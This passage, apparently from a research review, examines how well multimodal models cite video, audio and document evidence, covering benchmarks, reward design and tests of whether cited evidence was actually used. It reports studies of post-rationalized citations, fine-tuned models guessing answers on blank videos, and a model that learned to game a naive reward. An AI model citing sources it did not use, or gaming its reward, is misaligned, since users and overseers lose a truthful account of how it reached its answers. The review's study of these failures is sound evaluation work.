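The last two are harmless. The precision figures matter more, because the 0.65 in the correlation table is a correlation with people's precision. That number is wrong if the mistake is in the underlying data, but not if someone only copied a column into the wrong place. Recomputing it from the individual labels would take a few minutes.

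### The same question for MiRAGE

Martin and colleagues used a different method to test MiRAGE, which scores articles that cite whole videos. For each of ten news events, they had three systems each produce an article. The first system wrote from memory and then attached a video to every sentence. The second received the right videos, and the third had to search for them.

People then made three kinds of judgment:

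- **Quality.** Three raters scored each article from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness, coherence, relevance and fluency, comparing it with a reference article.
- **Claims.** Three annotators computed InfoF1 by hand. They checked which facts in the article the reference supported, and which facts in the reference the article contained.
- **Grounding.** Five annotators watched the videos of the event and marked which of the article's facts the videos supported. Only one person judged each item, so there is no agreement rate.

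Martin and colleagues report Kendall correlations multiplied by 100. InfoF1 computed by people had an average correlation of 65.7 with quality. This is good, but some agreement was to be expected because both groups were comparing the same articles with the same reference. Grounding had an average correlation of only 11.9 with quality, which makes sense if an article written from memory can match a Wikipedia-style reference well and still contain facts that no video shows. In an earlier version of the paper, ROUGE, which counts words shared with the reference, also correlated well with quality (41 to 71) but poorly with grounding (−11.5). People who rate an article without watching the videos can't validate a measure of whether the videos support it.

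The automatic scores matched human judgment more closely when they used the videos. With Qwen3.5 as the judge, InfoP, the share of facts that the event's videos support, had a correlation of 73.3 with the human grounding judgments. The correlation was only 26.7 for CiteP, the share of facts that the cited videos support.

These numbers sound precise but rest on very few comparisons. Three systems make three pairs, so if there are no ties, the Kendall correlation for one event can only be 100, 33.3, −33.3 or −100. Ten events make 30 pairs in all. The published values fit these counts:

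| Automatic score and judge | Kendall × 100 | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| InfoP, Qwen3.5 | 73.3 | 26 of 30 |
| CiteP, Qwen3.5 | 26.7 | 19 of 30 |
| InfoP, CLUE | 20.0 | 18 of 30 |
| CiteP, CLUE | −6.7 | 14 of 30 |

A score that ordered the articles at random would get between about −40 and 40 in 95% of such studies. Only the 73.3 is clearly better than chance, and it fell to 20.0 when CLUE, a smaller model, was the judge. CLUE was only about five points less accurate than Qwen3.5 on single claims with visual support, so testing a judge on single claims doesn't reliably show how well it will rank articles. The −6.7 seems inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that InfoP and CiteP both consistently correlate with grounding.

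The low result for CiteP may not mean the metric is flawed, however. The annotators checked each fact against all the relevant videos, not just the cited ones, so they would rate an article with true facts and wrong citations highly, while CiteP would correctly give it a low score. The WikiVideo study includes no human judgments of the citations themselves, so it can't show whether CiteP measures them properly.

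Martin and colleagues had human judgments of citation support for RAGTIME, a task in which systems write reports from texts in several languages. CiteP's correlation with those judgments was 79.2 with Qwen3.5 and 71.3 with CLUE, compared with 66.3 for an older sentence-level method. The formula seems to work for text, but it is still unclear whether it works for video.

In the third dataset, from the MAGMaR shared task, people gave each report only an overall score. CiteP's correlation with those scores was −33.1 under Qwen3.5 and −15.9 under CLUE. Because quality and grounding were only weakly related in the WikiVideo study, we can conclude little about CiteP from these results, except that it shouldn't be used as a measure of overall quality.

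### What a convincing validation would include

To check a metric against human judgment, people have to judge the same thing the metric does. MuRGAt's annotators did this by playing the cited seconds and deciding whether they established the fact. What the raters can perceive also matters. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) tests scores for audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind people what is happening on screen. A score based on a human-written description correlated at −0.264 with blind and low-vision listeners' ratings of accuracy, while a score based on the video and transcript correlated at 0.244. With 28 ratings, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Listeners who can't see the picture have to judge accuracy by whether the narration sounds plausible, so even a perfectly accurate score might not match their ratings.

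The correlation should also be compared with how well people agree with each other, which serves as a ceiling. *AVC-Reward* (2026), which presents a score for how well sound and picture fit together in generated videos, reports both figures. On videos where the two are related in less obvious ways, human agreement was 0.934, compared with 0.703 for the best automatic score. Measuring the ceiling for MuRGAt would require a second group of people to score the same responses from start to finish. The 0.92 estimated above for recall is a poor substitute, because people's disagreements may cluster as well.

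Comparing answers to the same question is more informative than ranking a handful of models. *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026) treats the correlation across its five systems as supporting evidence only. Its main test uses 122 pairs of video captions for which people preferred one to the other. Its new metric scored the preferred caption higher in 77.9% of pairs, and the result was stable across four judge models. CIDEr, an older metric based on shared phrases, did so in 47.5%, which is no better than chance. Wan and colleagues' annotations already contain 120 such pairs, six from the four responses to each of 20 questions. They could report how often the pipeline ranks a pair the same way people do, both for the full score and for recall alone.

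The next study should add more questions rather than collect more responses to each one. Estimating a correlation of about 0.6 to within ±0.1 requires roughly 160 independent responses. At the speed of MuRGAt's annotators, splitting that many responses into facts would take about 28 hours, plus the time to check the clips. That is a reasonable amount of work for a benchmark that other researchers will rely on. None of these questions should have been used to choose the judges or prompts.

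The results should report recall separately for each dataset and show the average human and automatic scores next to the correlations. They should also include the simple citation counter as a baseline and at least one judge from outside the Gemini family for the evidence step. Anyone who replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash with a newer judge would need to repeat the comparison with human judgment, but could reuse the same human labels.

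## How well models cite and what improves it

Wan and colleagues used their automatic pipeline to score eight models, all from 2025. The table gives the results when the models cited as they answered. Coverage is the share of verifiable sentences with a citation, F1 measures the quality of the citations, and the MuRGAt-Score combines the two. The last three models in the table can't process sound.

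| Model | WorldSense: coverage | WorldSense: F1 | WorldSense: score | Video-MMMU: coverage | Video-MMMU: F1 | Video-MMMU: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 | 65.4 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 47.6 | 53.3 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
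| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 39.0 | 52.0 | 25.5 | 30.2 | 40.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 38.5 | 56.1 | 30.8 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Molmo2 | 69.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 | 82.6 | 21.4 | 19.3 |

Wan and colleagues report best scores of 69.2 on WorldSense and 56.9 on Video-MMMU, both by Gemini 3 Flash. The model reached 69.2 by adding its citations after answering.

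They also say that coverage is generally high and that citation quality is the bottleneck. That is true of Gemini 3 Flash but not of most of the others. On WorldSense, F1 varies only from 50 to 67, while coverage varies from 39 to 96, so the models differ mainly in how often they cite. On the lectures in Video-MMMU, the Gemini models' F1 stays about the same, and that of the other five falls. (Human annotators found much less support for the Gemini models' lecture citations than the pipeline did, so those F1 values may be too high.)

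There don't seem to be any published MuRGAt scores for models released in the second half of 2026. EvaOmni's results for Gemini 3.7 Flash suggest that newer models still have trouble identifying exactly where the evidence starts and ends, even when they find roughly the right moment.

### Why Gemini 3 Pro scores below Gemini 3 Flash

Pro scores 15 points below Flash on Video-MMMU entirely because it cites a smaller share of its sentences. If Pro had cited as large a share as Flash and kept its own citation quality, it would have scored about 0.882 × 67.3 = 59.4, above Flash's 56.9.

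The gap is therefore poor evidence for Wan and colleagues' view that stronger models answer from memory and invent citations to match. Pro may have answered from memory and left those sentences uncited, but that would be less misleading than inventing citations. It may also have cited a slide once and then written several sentences about it. Checking whether the video supports Pro's uncited sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

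The human annotations fit Wan and colleagues' reading slightly better, because annotators found less support for Pro's lecture citations than for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But ten questions are too few to settle this, and they didn't score Gemini 3 Flash.

Wan and colleagues also compare two descriptions of the same clip. Gemini 2.5 Flash described one man speaking into a microphone and scored 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro described two men at a table with microphones and scored 0.09. Wan and colleagues think Pro tends to combine several camera shots into one scene that no single cited frame shows. If so, models that describe one shot at a time would tend to score higher, even when the combined description is true of the video.

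### Asking for citations

Wan and colleagues conclude that requiring a model to cite affects its accuracy differently depending on the task. They say it slightly lowers accuracy on WorldSense, where the questions are mostly about recognising what happens, and often raises it on Video-MMMU, where the questions require more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fits this pattern, falling from 71.4% to 70.0% on WorldSense and rising from 85.3% to 86.0% on Video-MMMU.

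The full table doesn't support the pattern. On WorldSense, five models lost accuracy and three gained, for an average change of +0.3 points. On Video-MMMU, four lost and four gained, for an average change of −0.2 points.

The largest change was Qwen3-VL-Thinking's 9-point gain on Video-MMMU. The paper's text attributes this gain to Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, but the table shows that model's accuracy falling by 2 points. With 100 questions, if citing switched 20 answers between right and wrong, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. So the experiment can't show whether citing has a small effect on accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

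### Adding citations afterwards

In post-hoc attribution, a model first answers without citations. It then receives the video again with its own answer and adds citations where they are needed. It must not change the wording or the answer, so its accuracy stays the same.

On WorldSense, this raised the scores of seven of the eight models, mostly by raising coverage. Gemini 3 Pro's coverage rose from 78.3% to 97.0%, but its F1 rose only from 64.9 to 67.1. Qwen3-VL-Instruct's F1 improved the most, from 25.5 to 69.4, slightly above the 69.2 that Wan and colleagues call the best score. This model can't process audio and answered only half of the questions correctly.

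On Video-MMMU, all three Gemini models scored lower, by 3.5 to 12.8 points, and their F1 fell from 63–67 to 43–48. Wan and colleagues explain this with the example of a sentence about a circuit reaching a steady-state current of 2 amperes. When the model cited as it answered, it gave one citation, to an oscilloscope at 3:45. The post-hoc version had four, including one that cited a frame at 0:10 for the word "circuit". Wan and colleagues think the model had worked out much of its answer from background knowledge and then had to find something in the video to cite for it.

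The Gemini models' recall also fell, from about 70% to about 50%. Unnecessary citations would lower only precision, so many of the facts had no support in the cited segments.

On the lectures, post-hoc attribution improved all four Qwen models, though it hurt some others. Qwen3-VL-Instruct rose from 17.5 to 42.3. The Qwen models had the most to gain because they had cited few sentences while answering. A separate citation step probably also helped Qwen3-Omni-Thinking with formatting, since it often failed to write valid timestamps while solving the problem.

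The comparison also changes both when citations are added and how the answer is written. A model that knows it must cite may write more sentences that are easy to cite, while the post-hoc method starts from an answer written without citations in mind. A cleaner test would remove the citations from an answer that had them and ask the model to put them back. If F1 still fell, the cause would be adding citations after the answer was written.

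### Reasoning for longer

Wan and colleagues also varied how much the Gemini 3 models reasoned before answering. On WorldSense, Flash's score fell from 69.7 at the minimal setting to 64.4 at the high one, while Pro's rose from 45.6 at the low setting to 51.7 at the high one. Wan and colleagues suggest that the hidden reasoning of Flash, the smaller model, becomes disconnected from the evidence.

That claim seems too strong. Most of the drop in Flash's score came between the minimal and low settings, and the score then stayed between 63.8 and 65.2. On Video-MMMU, Flash's score rose from 55.3 to 56.9. Pro's score rose on both datasets, going from 32.4 to 41.8 on Video-MMMU. Almost all of Pro's gain on each dataset came from citing more sentences, since its F1 rose by one point or less.

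Flash with minimal reasoning was about as accurate as Pro with high reasoning (70.0% each on WorldSense, and 86.3% versus 86.0% on Video-MMMU) and had a much higher citation score on both benchmarks, which may be the more useful result for a developer.

### Searching for evidence before answering

The highest citation scores came from having the model write a short program instead of an answer. A program in this method combines three operations:

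1. Find the moments that match a description, such as "boy holding ball".
2. Describe what happens at one of those moments.
3. Combine the descriptions into an answer, without access to the video.

After each step, a check tests whether the evidence supports the output. Because each description comes from a known moment, the program can attach the citation automatically. Wan and colleagues tried programs written as code and as plain-language steps. In half of the versions, the model searched for the moments with a tool, and in the other half it chose the timestamps itself. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense:

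| Method | Coverage | F1 | MuRGAt-Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while answering | 95.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Citing afterwards | 95.1 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Code, model's own timestamps | 96.2 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Code, search tool | 97.3 | 78.7 | 76.4 | 60.0 |
| Plain language, model's own timestamps | 97.7 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Plain language, search tool | 99.0 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 58.6 |

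On average, the programs scored 9.6 points higher than citing while answering, but were 7.4 points less accurate. Coverage was already high, so nearly all of the gain came from better citations. Some of the gain may reflect agreement between two similar judges, because the check after each step is nearly the same test the pipeline applies.

The loss of accuracy probably comes from splitting up the task. One question asked how many times a high note appears, and the correct answer was twice. The code with the search tool found too many candidate moments and counted them all. The last operation also can't recover anything that the descriptions left out. On Video-MMMU, for which Wan and colleagues report only the programs' accuracy, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 90.0% to 84.7%. (Their main table gives its accuracy without citations as 86.8%.)

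A model could answer in the usual way and then use the search tool to find evidence for each sentence. This would leave its accuracy unchanged and might keep most of the benefit.

Gathering evidence before writing doesn't always make the content worse. Yan and colleagues had the same model write claims about news events from several videos, with and without a list of relevant moments. The list raised information quality (InfoF1) from 0.800 to 0.869, while CiteP, which measures how well the cited videos support the claims, fell only from 0.990 to 0.939. Their model still received the chosen frames as it wrote, whereas the last step of Wan and colleagues' programs has no access to the video.

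### Results on EG-VQA

EG-VQA evaluates some newer models. The table gives the share of fully correct answers, an F1 score for the timing of the evidence alone, and EG-F1, which also requires a matching description. EG-Reasoner is a small model that Huang and colleagues trained for the task, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| | Answers (%) | Times only (F1) | EG-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.7 | 73.8 | 56.3 |
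| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 |
| EG-Reasoner | 26.9 | 37.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 24.1 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.8 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3 | 13.9 | 3.3 |

The stricter EG-F1 settings depend heavily on wording, so the times column is a better guide to whether a model found the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna scored less than half as well as people on times and about a fifth as well on EG-F1. The models received 64 frames per video, or about one every three seconds. The average piece of evidence lasts 34 seconds, so this coarse sampling can't explain much of the gap.

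EG-Reasoner's lead over Luna on EG-F1 could be due to chance. Luna's percentages are consistent with a sample of about 390 questions, not the full test set of 2,889, and a sample that small would give its EG-F1 a margin of error of around two points. EG-Reasoner's lead on times alone, 37.9 against 32.8, is more convincing.

These scores can't be compared with MuRGAt's because the two benchmarks accept different citations. MuRGAt accepts any segment judged to support the claim, whereas EG-F1 accepts only the events that annotators marked in advance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.1 and 41.5 on MuRGAt's two datasets but 5.0 on EG-VQA. Because the scoring rules differ, this gap doesn't mean it cited ten times worse on EG-VQA. People reach only 56.3 on EG-F1, and nobody has measured how well people would cite under MuRGAt's rules.

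### Rewarding a model for its evidence

Huang and colleagues trained EG-Reasoner by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Their method, GRPO, samples eight responses to each question and compares each reward with the average of the eight. The reward is

*R* = 0.1 × format + 0.6 × evidence + 0.3 × answer

The evidence part is the sum of EG-F1, with its thresholds, and a soft version without thresholds. In the soft version, each matched pair counts as its temporal IoU multiplied by the similarity of the descriptions. If these products add up to *S*, the model lists *p* items, and the annotators marked *g*, the soft score is 2*S*/(*p* + *g*).

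In the lemon battery example, the model listed three items, two of which matched marked events. The products are 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.59 and 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19, so the soft score is 2 × 0.78 / 5 = 0.31. Narrowing the LED's range from 60–88 seconds to 65–88 would raise the soft score to 0.33, but EG-F1 at the loosest setting would stay at 0.8 because the item had already passed.

Small steps like this matter most early in training. An untrained model's evidence rarely passes both thresholds, so all eight responses usually get zero for EG-F1 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The soft score can still rank evidence that is nearly correct above evidence that is far off.

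| Training | Answers (%) | Times only (F1) | EG-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| Imitating reference responses | 13.1 | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Rewards for format and answer only | 22.2 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus EG-F1 | 24.0 | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus EG-F1 and the soft score | 26.9 | 37.9 | 12.3 |

Rewarding answers improved them but barely changed the evidence. Adding only EG-F1 to the reward didn't improve the evidence either, so the soft score was essential. The full reward also gave the best answers, which suggests that a model can learn to find better evidence in training without losing accuracy.

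Part of the improvement in answers may come from learning what EG-VQA's answers look like, since GPT-4o wrote the training and test questions from the same prompts. EG-Reasoner beat Luna on "what if" questions (48.2% against 40.4%) but did about half as well on questions that simply ask what happens (14.2% against 27.1%). The improvement in locating evidence, however, also appeared on NExT-GQA, where people marked the times. The share of questions with a correct answer and well-located evidence rose there from 11.1% to 23.3% without further training.

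### Newer training methods

Later work disagrees about whether to reward the answer and the evidence together. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ASSEMBLE*, give credit for citations only when the answer is correct. Their model reads a catalog of timestamped descriptions of the video and cites entries from it. Apart from small terms for format, length and the order of citations, the reward is

*R* = *A* + 0.5 × *A* × *P*

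where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *P* is the model's citation precision, based on whether the cited entries overlap the marked evidence. A model therefore can't make up for a wrong answer with good citations.

Training with the full reward, rather than on answers alone, raised the share of questions with both a correct answer and mostly overlapping citations by 3.3, 0.8 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 1.6 and 3.5 points on the first two and was nearly unchanged on the third. Wu and colleagues also report an EG-F1 of 41.5 on EG-VQA, but this isn't comparable with EG-Reasoner's 12.3 because their model selects from ready-made, timestamped descriptions.

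A control that citation studies often lack replaced the model's citations with random catalog entries of about the same total length. On the benchmark CG-Bench, the share of questions that passed dropped from 27.3% to 4.8%. On Video-Holmes, it dropped only from 16.8% to 15.7%. The citations there covered about half of the video on average, and any overlap with the evidence counted, so random citations usually did as well as the model's.

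Shu and colleagues get better results by rewarding only the location of the evidence. They point out that rewarding correct answers also rewards responses that cite the wrong moment. They first trained a model to imitate examples with carefully chosen evidence, then rewarded it for temporal IoU alone. Its accuracy improved about as much as with a reward for correct answers.

Checking the training examples also helped. Shu and colleagues kept an example only if two judge models could answer the question from the marked clip alone but not from the video without that clip. Only about 10% of a 20,000-example mixture of existing training data passed, so they built a new set of 20,000. After training to imitate these examples, the model located the evidence (with an IoU of at least 0.3) for 68.1% of questions in their own test, up from 46.0%. With the same number of unchecked examples, it reached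 60.0%.

Other methods change how strictly the reward treats boundaries. *Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering* (2026) trains a model on long pieces of evidence first and short ones later. Its reward uses IoP instead of IoU, so it depends more on finding the event than on matching the event's exact boundaries. For speech, this could teach a model to cite only one second of a sentence. *MCite-RL* (2026), which covers citing regions of document pages, avoids a similar problem by using two rewards. One rewards the model during the search for keeping all of the evidence in view, and the other rewards it at the end for a precise citation.

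Two methods also reward models for using the right modality. In *CogniRoute* (2026), a judge gives full marks to reasoning that uses the required modality and names a specific detail, such as a speaker sounding hesitant. A vague phrase like "from the audio" earns much less. A model could still invent the detail, so a separate reward for timing is also useful.

*Open-OmniCoach* (2026) combines modality and time in one score. For each modality *m* that contains marked evidence, it computes a score *q*<sub>*m*</sub> for how well the model's time ranges match the marked ones, then takes a weighted average:

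*q* = Σ λ<sub>*m*</sub> *q*<sub>*m*</sub> / Σ λ<sub>*m*</sub>

With equal weights, a model that perfectly located the manager's chart but missed her remark would get 0.5. This scoring is close to MuRGAt's requirements for a citation, and unlike MuRGAt's precision, it can penalise a range that is too long. But it requires training data in which people have marked both the modality and the time. EvaOmni has such marks for 1,027 questions, far fewer than the 20,000 examples that Shu and colleagues used.

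## Whether the cited evidence is what the model used

A model may take the sign convention in the lecture on forces from what it learned in training and only afterwards search the video for a moment that matches. Its citation can be correct, but the same model might state the usual convention even when a lecturer uses the opposite one.

A model can cite a source that supports a statement but played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the source both supports the statement and helped cause it.

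Researchers tested Command R+, a text model, by copying short phrases from its answers into other passages. When they put the phrase into a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, the model cited that passage for the same statement 57% of the time. With a random passage, it did so 12% of the time. They conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. That seems too strong, because the model may have learned the fact from the original passage and then chosen its citation by matching words. The test shows that a citation is an unreliable guide to which passage the model used, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

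When Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on one set of web questions. Three search agents trained from that model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the model without the planted words. In one version of the test, this control showed that the planted words had not increased citations. The model cited the altered passages 79% to 90% of the time, but it had already cited these passages for another sentence, and it cited them every time when the planted words were absent.

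### Hiding the evidence and replaying the answer

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, measure use in recordings and documents as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and the researchers keep its answer word for word.
2. They divide the input into units, each of which is about one second of sound or video, one image or one passage of text.
3. They hide some units behind black frames, silence, a black image or blank text. The replacement has the same length as the original, so everything else stays at the same time.
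4. They run the model through its own answer again and record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word).

Let *x* be the full input, *H* the hidden units and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*T*</sub> the tokens of the answer. Then:

*ℓ*(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, earlier tokens), summed over the tokens

Drop(*H*) = *ℓ*(*x*) − *ℓ*(*x* with *H* hidden)

Lift = Drop(chosen units) − average Drop(the same number of random units)

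Suppose the answer about the bridge has four tokens, and the last is "March". With the full recording, the model gives "March" a probability of 0.8. That probability falls to 0.2 when the researchers silence the engineer's remark and to 0.7 when they silence four random seconds. The probabilities of the other three tokens don't change. The drop is ln(0.8/0.2)/4 = 0.347 for the remark and ln(0.8/0.7)/4 = 0.033 for the random seconds, so the lift is 0.313.

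Real lifts are usually smaller because a long answer has many tokens that depend little on the recording. The replay also keeps earlier sentences, so if the model has already written that the bridge reopens in March, it can predict "March" in its conclusion without the recording.

The random comparison matters because hiding anything can disturb a model. Yan and colleagues tried replacing text with an average of the model's internal input values instead of blanks. Hiding one random passage this way caused a loss of 1.70 per token, compared with 0.03 for blanks, so the test would mostly have measured damage from the replacement.

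Studies that have the model answer again also need a control for chance. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) scrambled the frames that a video agent had retrieved, and its answer changed 63.9% of the time. But the answer also changed 34.6% of the time when they reran the same steps with the frames intact, so only the difference of 29.3 points is evidence that the agent used the frames.

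### Adding up attention over each second

Hiding units one at a time takes one extra model run per unit, or 41 for an average video in these tests. OmniTrace needs no extra runs. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model writes a token. These weights are set by many small components called attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can read.

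OmniTrace averages these weights over all heads in the last third of the model's layers. If *a*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) is the average weight on position *i* while the model writes token *t*, the score of a unit *S* for a sentence *C* is

score(*S*, *C*) = Σ Σ *a*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*), summed over the tokens *t* in *C* and the positions *i* in *S*

The method labels a unit as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times the average of the other units in the same modality, then merges neighbouring seconds into ranges.

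The alternative of tracing each token to the single position with the most attention fails for video because one second can take up hundreds of positions. If a second has 200 positions with a weight of 0.001 each, its total weight is 0.2, but a single question word with a weight of 0.03 still has the higher peak. On 1,000 development questions from NExT-GQA, the question text had the highest peak for about 98% of tokens. Even when only the video seconds were compared, ranking them by peak matched the human-marked evidence no better than chance. For sound and documents, a refined version of this method did about as well as OmniTrace on two models, but it lost 86% of the effect for sound on a third, MiniCPM-o 4.5.

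Attention shows where a model reads from but not whether that material changed the answer, so Yan and colleagues check OmniTrace's choices with the hiding test. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) goes further for text by intervening inside the model. It uses activation patching, which changes the activity of individual components, to find the ones that influence citations. It then uses those components to induce citations or suppress spurious ones.

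### The model's own citations

Yan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to compare ways of choosing which units to hide. The first three columns give the lift for the whole answer, normally from hiding either the top 20% of a recording or two of the 15 items in a document. The last column is explained below.

| How the units are chosen | Video | Sound | Documents | Documents: sentence specificity |
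|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the sentence | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 | 0.156 |
| The model's own citations | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.184 | 0.317 |
| OmniTrace | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 | 0.245 |
| Ranking by hiding units one by one | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.286 |

For sound, a lift of 0.077 means that each token's probability fell by about 7% more, on average, than when random seconds were silenced. The figure for the seconds the model itself cited is about 4%, barely more than for seconds that a separate model picked because they resembled the sentence.

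The citation row comes from a separate set of answers, written with a prompt that asked for citations. It counts only the answers with valid citations, which were 82% of those about documents but only 38% for sound and 31% for video. When both methods were compared on the same answers for sound, hiding the units OmniTrace chose had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the same number of units the model cited. The ratio was 1.7 for documents and about 1 for video.

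This is good evidence that the model's audio citations are a poor guide to what it used, but weak evidence of post-rationalization. Of the 120 answers with a time range, 32 repeated the example range from the instructions. Those citations are probably wrong, so hiding the cited seconds has little effect wherever the answer came from. Asking for citations also lowered this model's video accuracy from 72.3% to 55.3%, whereas the models that Wan and colleagues tested showed no consistent loss. We can't learn much about stronger models from one that handles the instruction this badly.

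The model's own citations do better in the last column, sentence specificity. This measures how much more a sentence's probability falls than the other sentences' probabilities when the researchers hide the evidence chosen for it. On documents, the model's citations scored 0.317, above both OmniTrace (0.245) and hiding units one by one (0.286). They apparently matched sources to sentences well, even though the cited evidence had less effect on the answer as a whole.

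MiniCPM-o 4.5's document citations beat OmniTrace on every measure, with a lift of 0.267 against 0.105 and a specificity of 0.903 against 0.098. Its video citations also had slightly more effect than OmniTrace's, but its sound citations had less. Some of the advantage on documents may come from scoring only the answers with citations, but that selection probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

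OmniTrace did unusually badly there because the useful attention was mostly in other layers. When Yan and colleagues trained a weight for each attention head, using 32 runs with units hidden for each training question, the lift on documents rose from 0.105 to 0.432. That is close to the 0.451 from hiding units one by one, but the training requires new data for every model.

### Finding citations in long documents

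Tran and colleagues also use attention, but only from eight of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B. To choose them, they took 90 questions with known evidence and replaced the evidence with text or an image of the same size from another document. A head scored well if its attention to that position fell after the swap. A head that always attends to the same position, whatever the content, wouldn't show a fall.

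Their method, MultAttnAttrib, then gives the model a document, a question and a finished answer, and cites the text or images that these heads attend to most. It takes about 2 seconds per question, compared with 16 seconds for asking the same model to write citations.

They tested it on their own benchmark, MultAttrEval, which has 2,285 questions about 49 documents. A model wrote each question and answer from a chosen piece of text, an image or both, so the evidence was known in advance. People checked a sample of 689 and found that the evidence supported 91.9% of the answers, although they counted an answer as supported if the evidence backed even one fact in it.

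These are F1 scores against the marked evidence on 608 of the questions:

| Method | Text | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, asked for citations | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-VL, asked to cite numbered passages and figures | 0.764 | 0.601 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-VL with MultAttnAttrib | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for citations | 0.596 | 0.732 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4 with search and image captions | 0.888 | 0.759 | 0.663 |

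MultAttnAttrib is useful for images. For text, numbering the passages helped Qwen3-VL more than using its attention to find the evidence, so the model could often locate the right passage but had trouble quoting it in the required form. Tran and colleagues call their method competitive with GPT-5.4. That is fair for images, but not for text when GPT-5.4 has a search tool.

These scores don't show whether a model used the cited evidence. MultAttnAttrib receives an answer that the model may not have generated, so its citations show which evidence the model attends to when processing the answer, not where the answer came from. The eight heads respond to changes in the evidence, but Tran and colleagues don't hide the cited passages to test whether the answer depends on them.

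### Better answers without more use of the evidence

Training can make a model more accurate without making it depend more on the evidence. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had been trained to find when an event happens in a video. Training had raised accuracy by 9 to 20 points. The researchers blacked out either the event or the same number of frames elsewhere and compared how much the correct answer's probability fell. Training had changed the difference between the two falls by no more than 0.09 per token in any model, well within the 0.23 that could arise by chance.

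Some of the accuracy gained from ordinary fine-tuning came from guessing. When given an entirely black video, the original model named a time for 12% of questions, while the fine-tuned model did so for 78%.

Jin and colleagues increased the model's dependence on the event by rewarding it directly, but only when the reward included a comparison with hiding random frames. When they rewarded just a large fall after hiding the event, the model learned to react to any missing frames. With the comparison, the difference between hiding the event and hiding random frames rose by 1.63 per token, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

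Shu and colleagues studied models that name a time range in a video before answering. Their measure, ReGAP, compares how much the model's confidence drops when they delete that range with how much it drops when they delete random stretches of the same length. A score of 0 means the range matters no more than any other part of the video. At a score of 1, deleting the range typically cuts the model's probability for its answer to about a half.

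On the videos with an inserted clip, nine of ten models trained to name their evidence scored lower than the general models they were built from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.60, while Video-Thinker, which was built from it, scored −0.01. Naming the wrong range explains part of this, but all ten also scored lower on the questions where they had found the right range.

They also changed the time range before the model wrote its answer, which tests more directly whether the model uses that range. When a model had named the wrong range, they substituted the right one and let the model continue. Accuracy on these questions rose by 22.6 points for the model they had trained to rely on its evidence, but by only 1.6 for Video-Thinker, whose answers therefore depended little on the time range.

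### Repeated evidence and human marks

The hiding test measures whether the model needs the hidden seconds when it still has everything else, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model ignored them. If the chair of the council meeting repeats the engineer's remark at 9:40, silencing either one may have little effect, even if the model used both.

Neighbouring seconds of video often show almost the same thing, which probably explains why the lifts for video are so small. It also makes hiding one second at a time a poor standard for video, because a second with a near-copy beside it looks unimportant unless both are hidden. The single-second method did better than OmniTrace when the researchers hid only the top 10% of each video (0.014 against 0.007), but worse when they hid half (0.020 against 0.027).

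The evidence a model is measured to use also only partly matches the evidence people mark. Yan and colleagues calculated how often a marked unit ranks above an unmarked one, where chance is 50%. OmniTrace scored 64% on video and 83% on documents. Ranking units by hiding them one at a time scored 55% and 72%, although the units it ranked highly generally affected the answer at least as much as OmniTrace's did. AlHamidi and colleagues likewise found only a weak relation between their scores and the times people marked.

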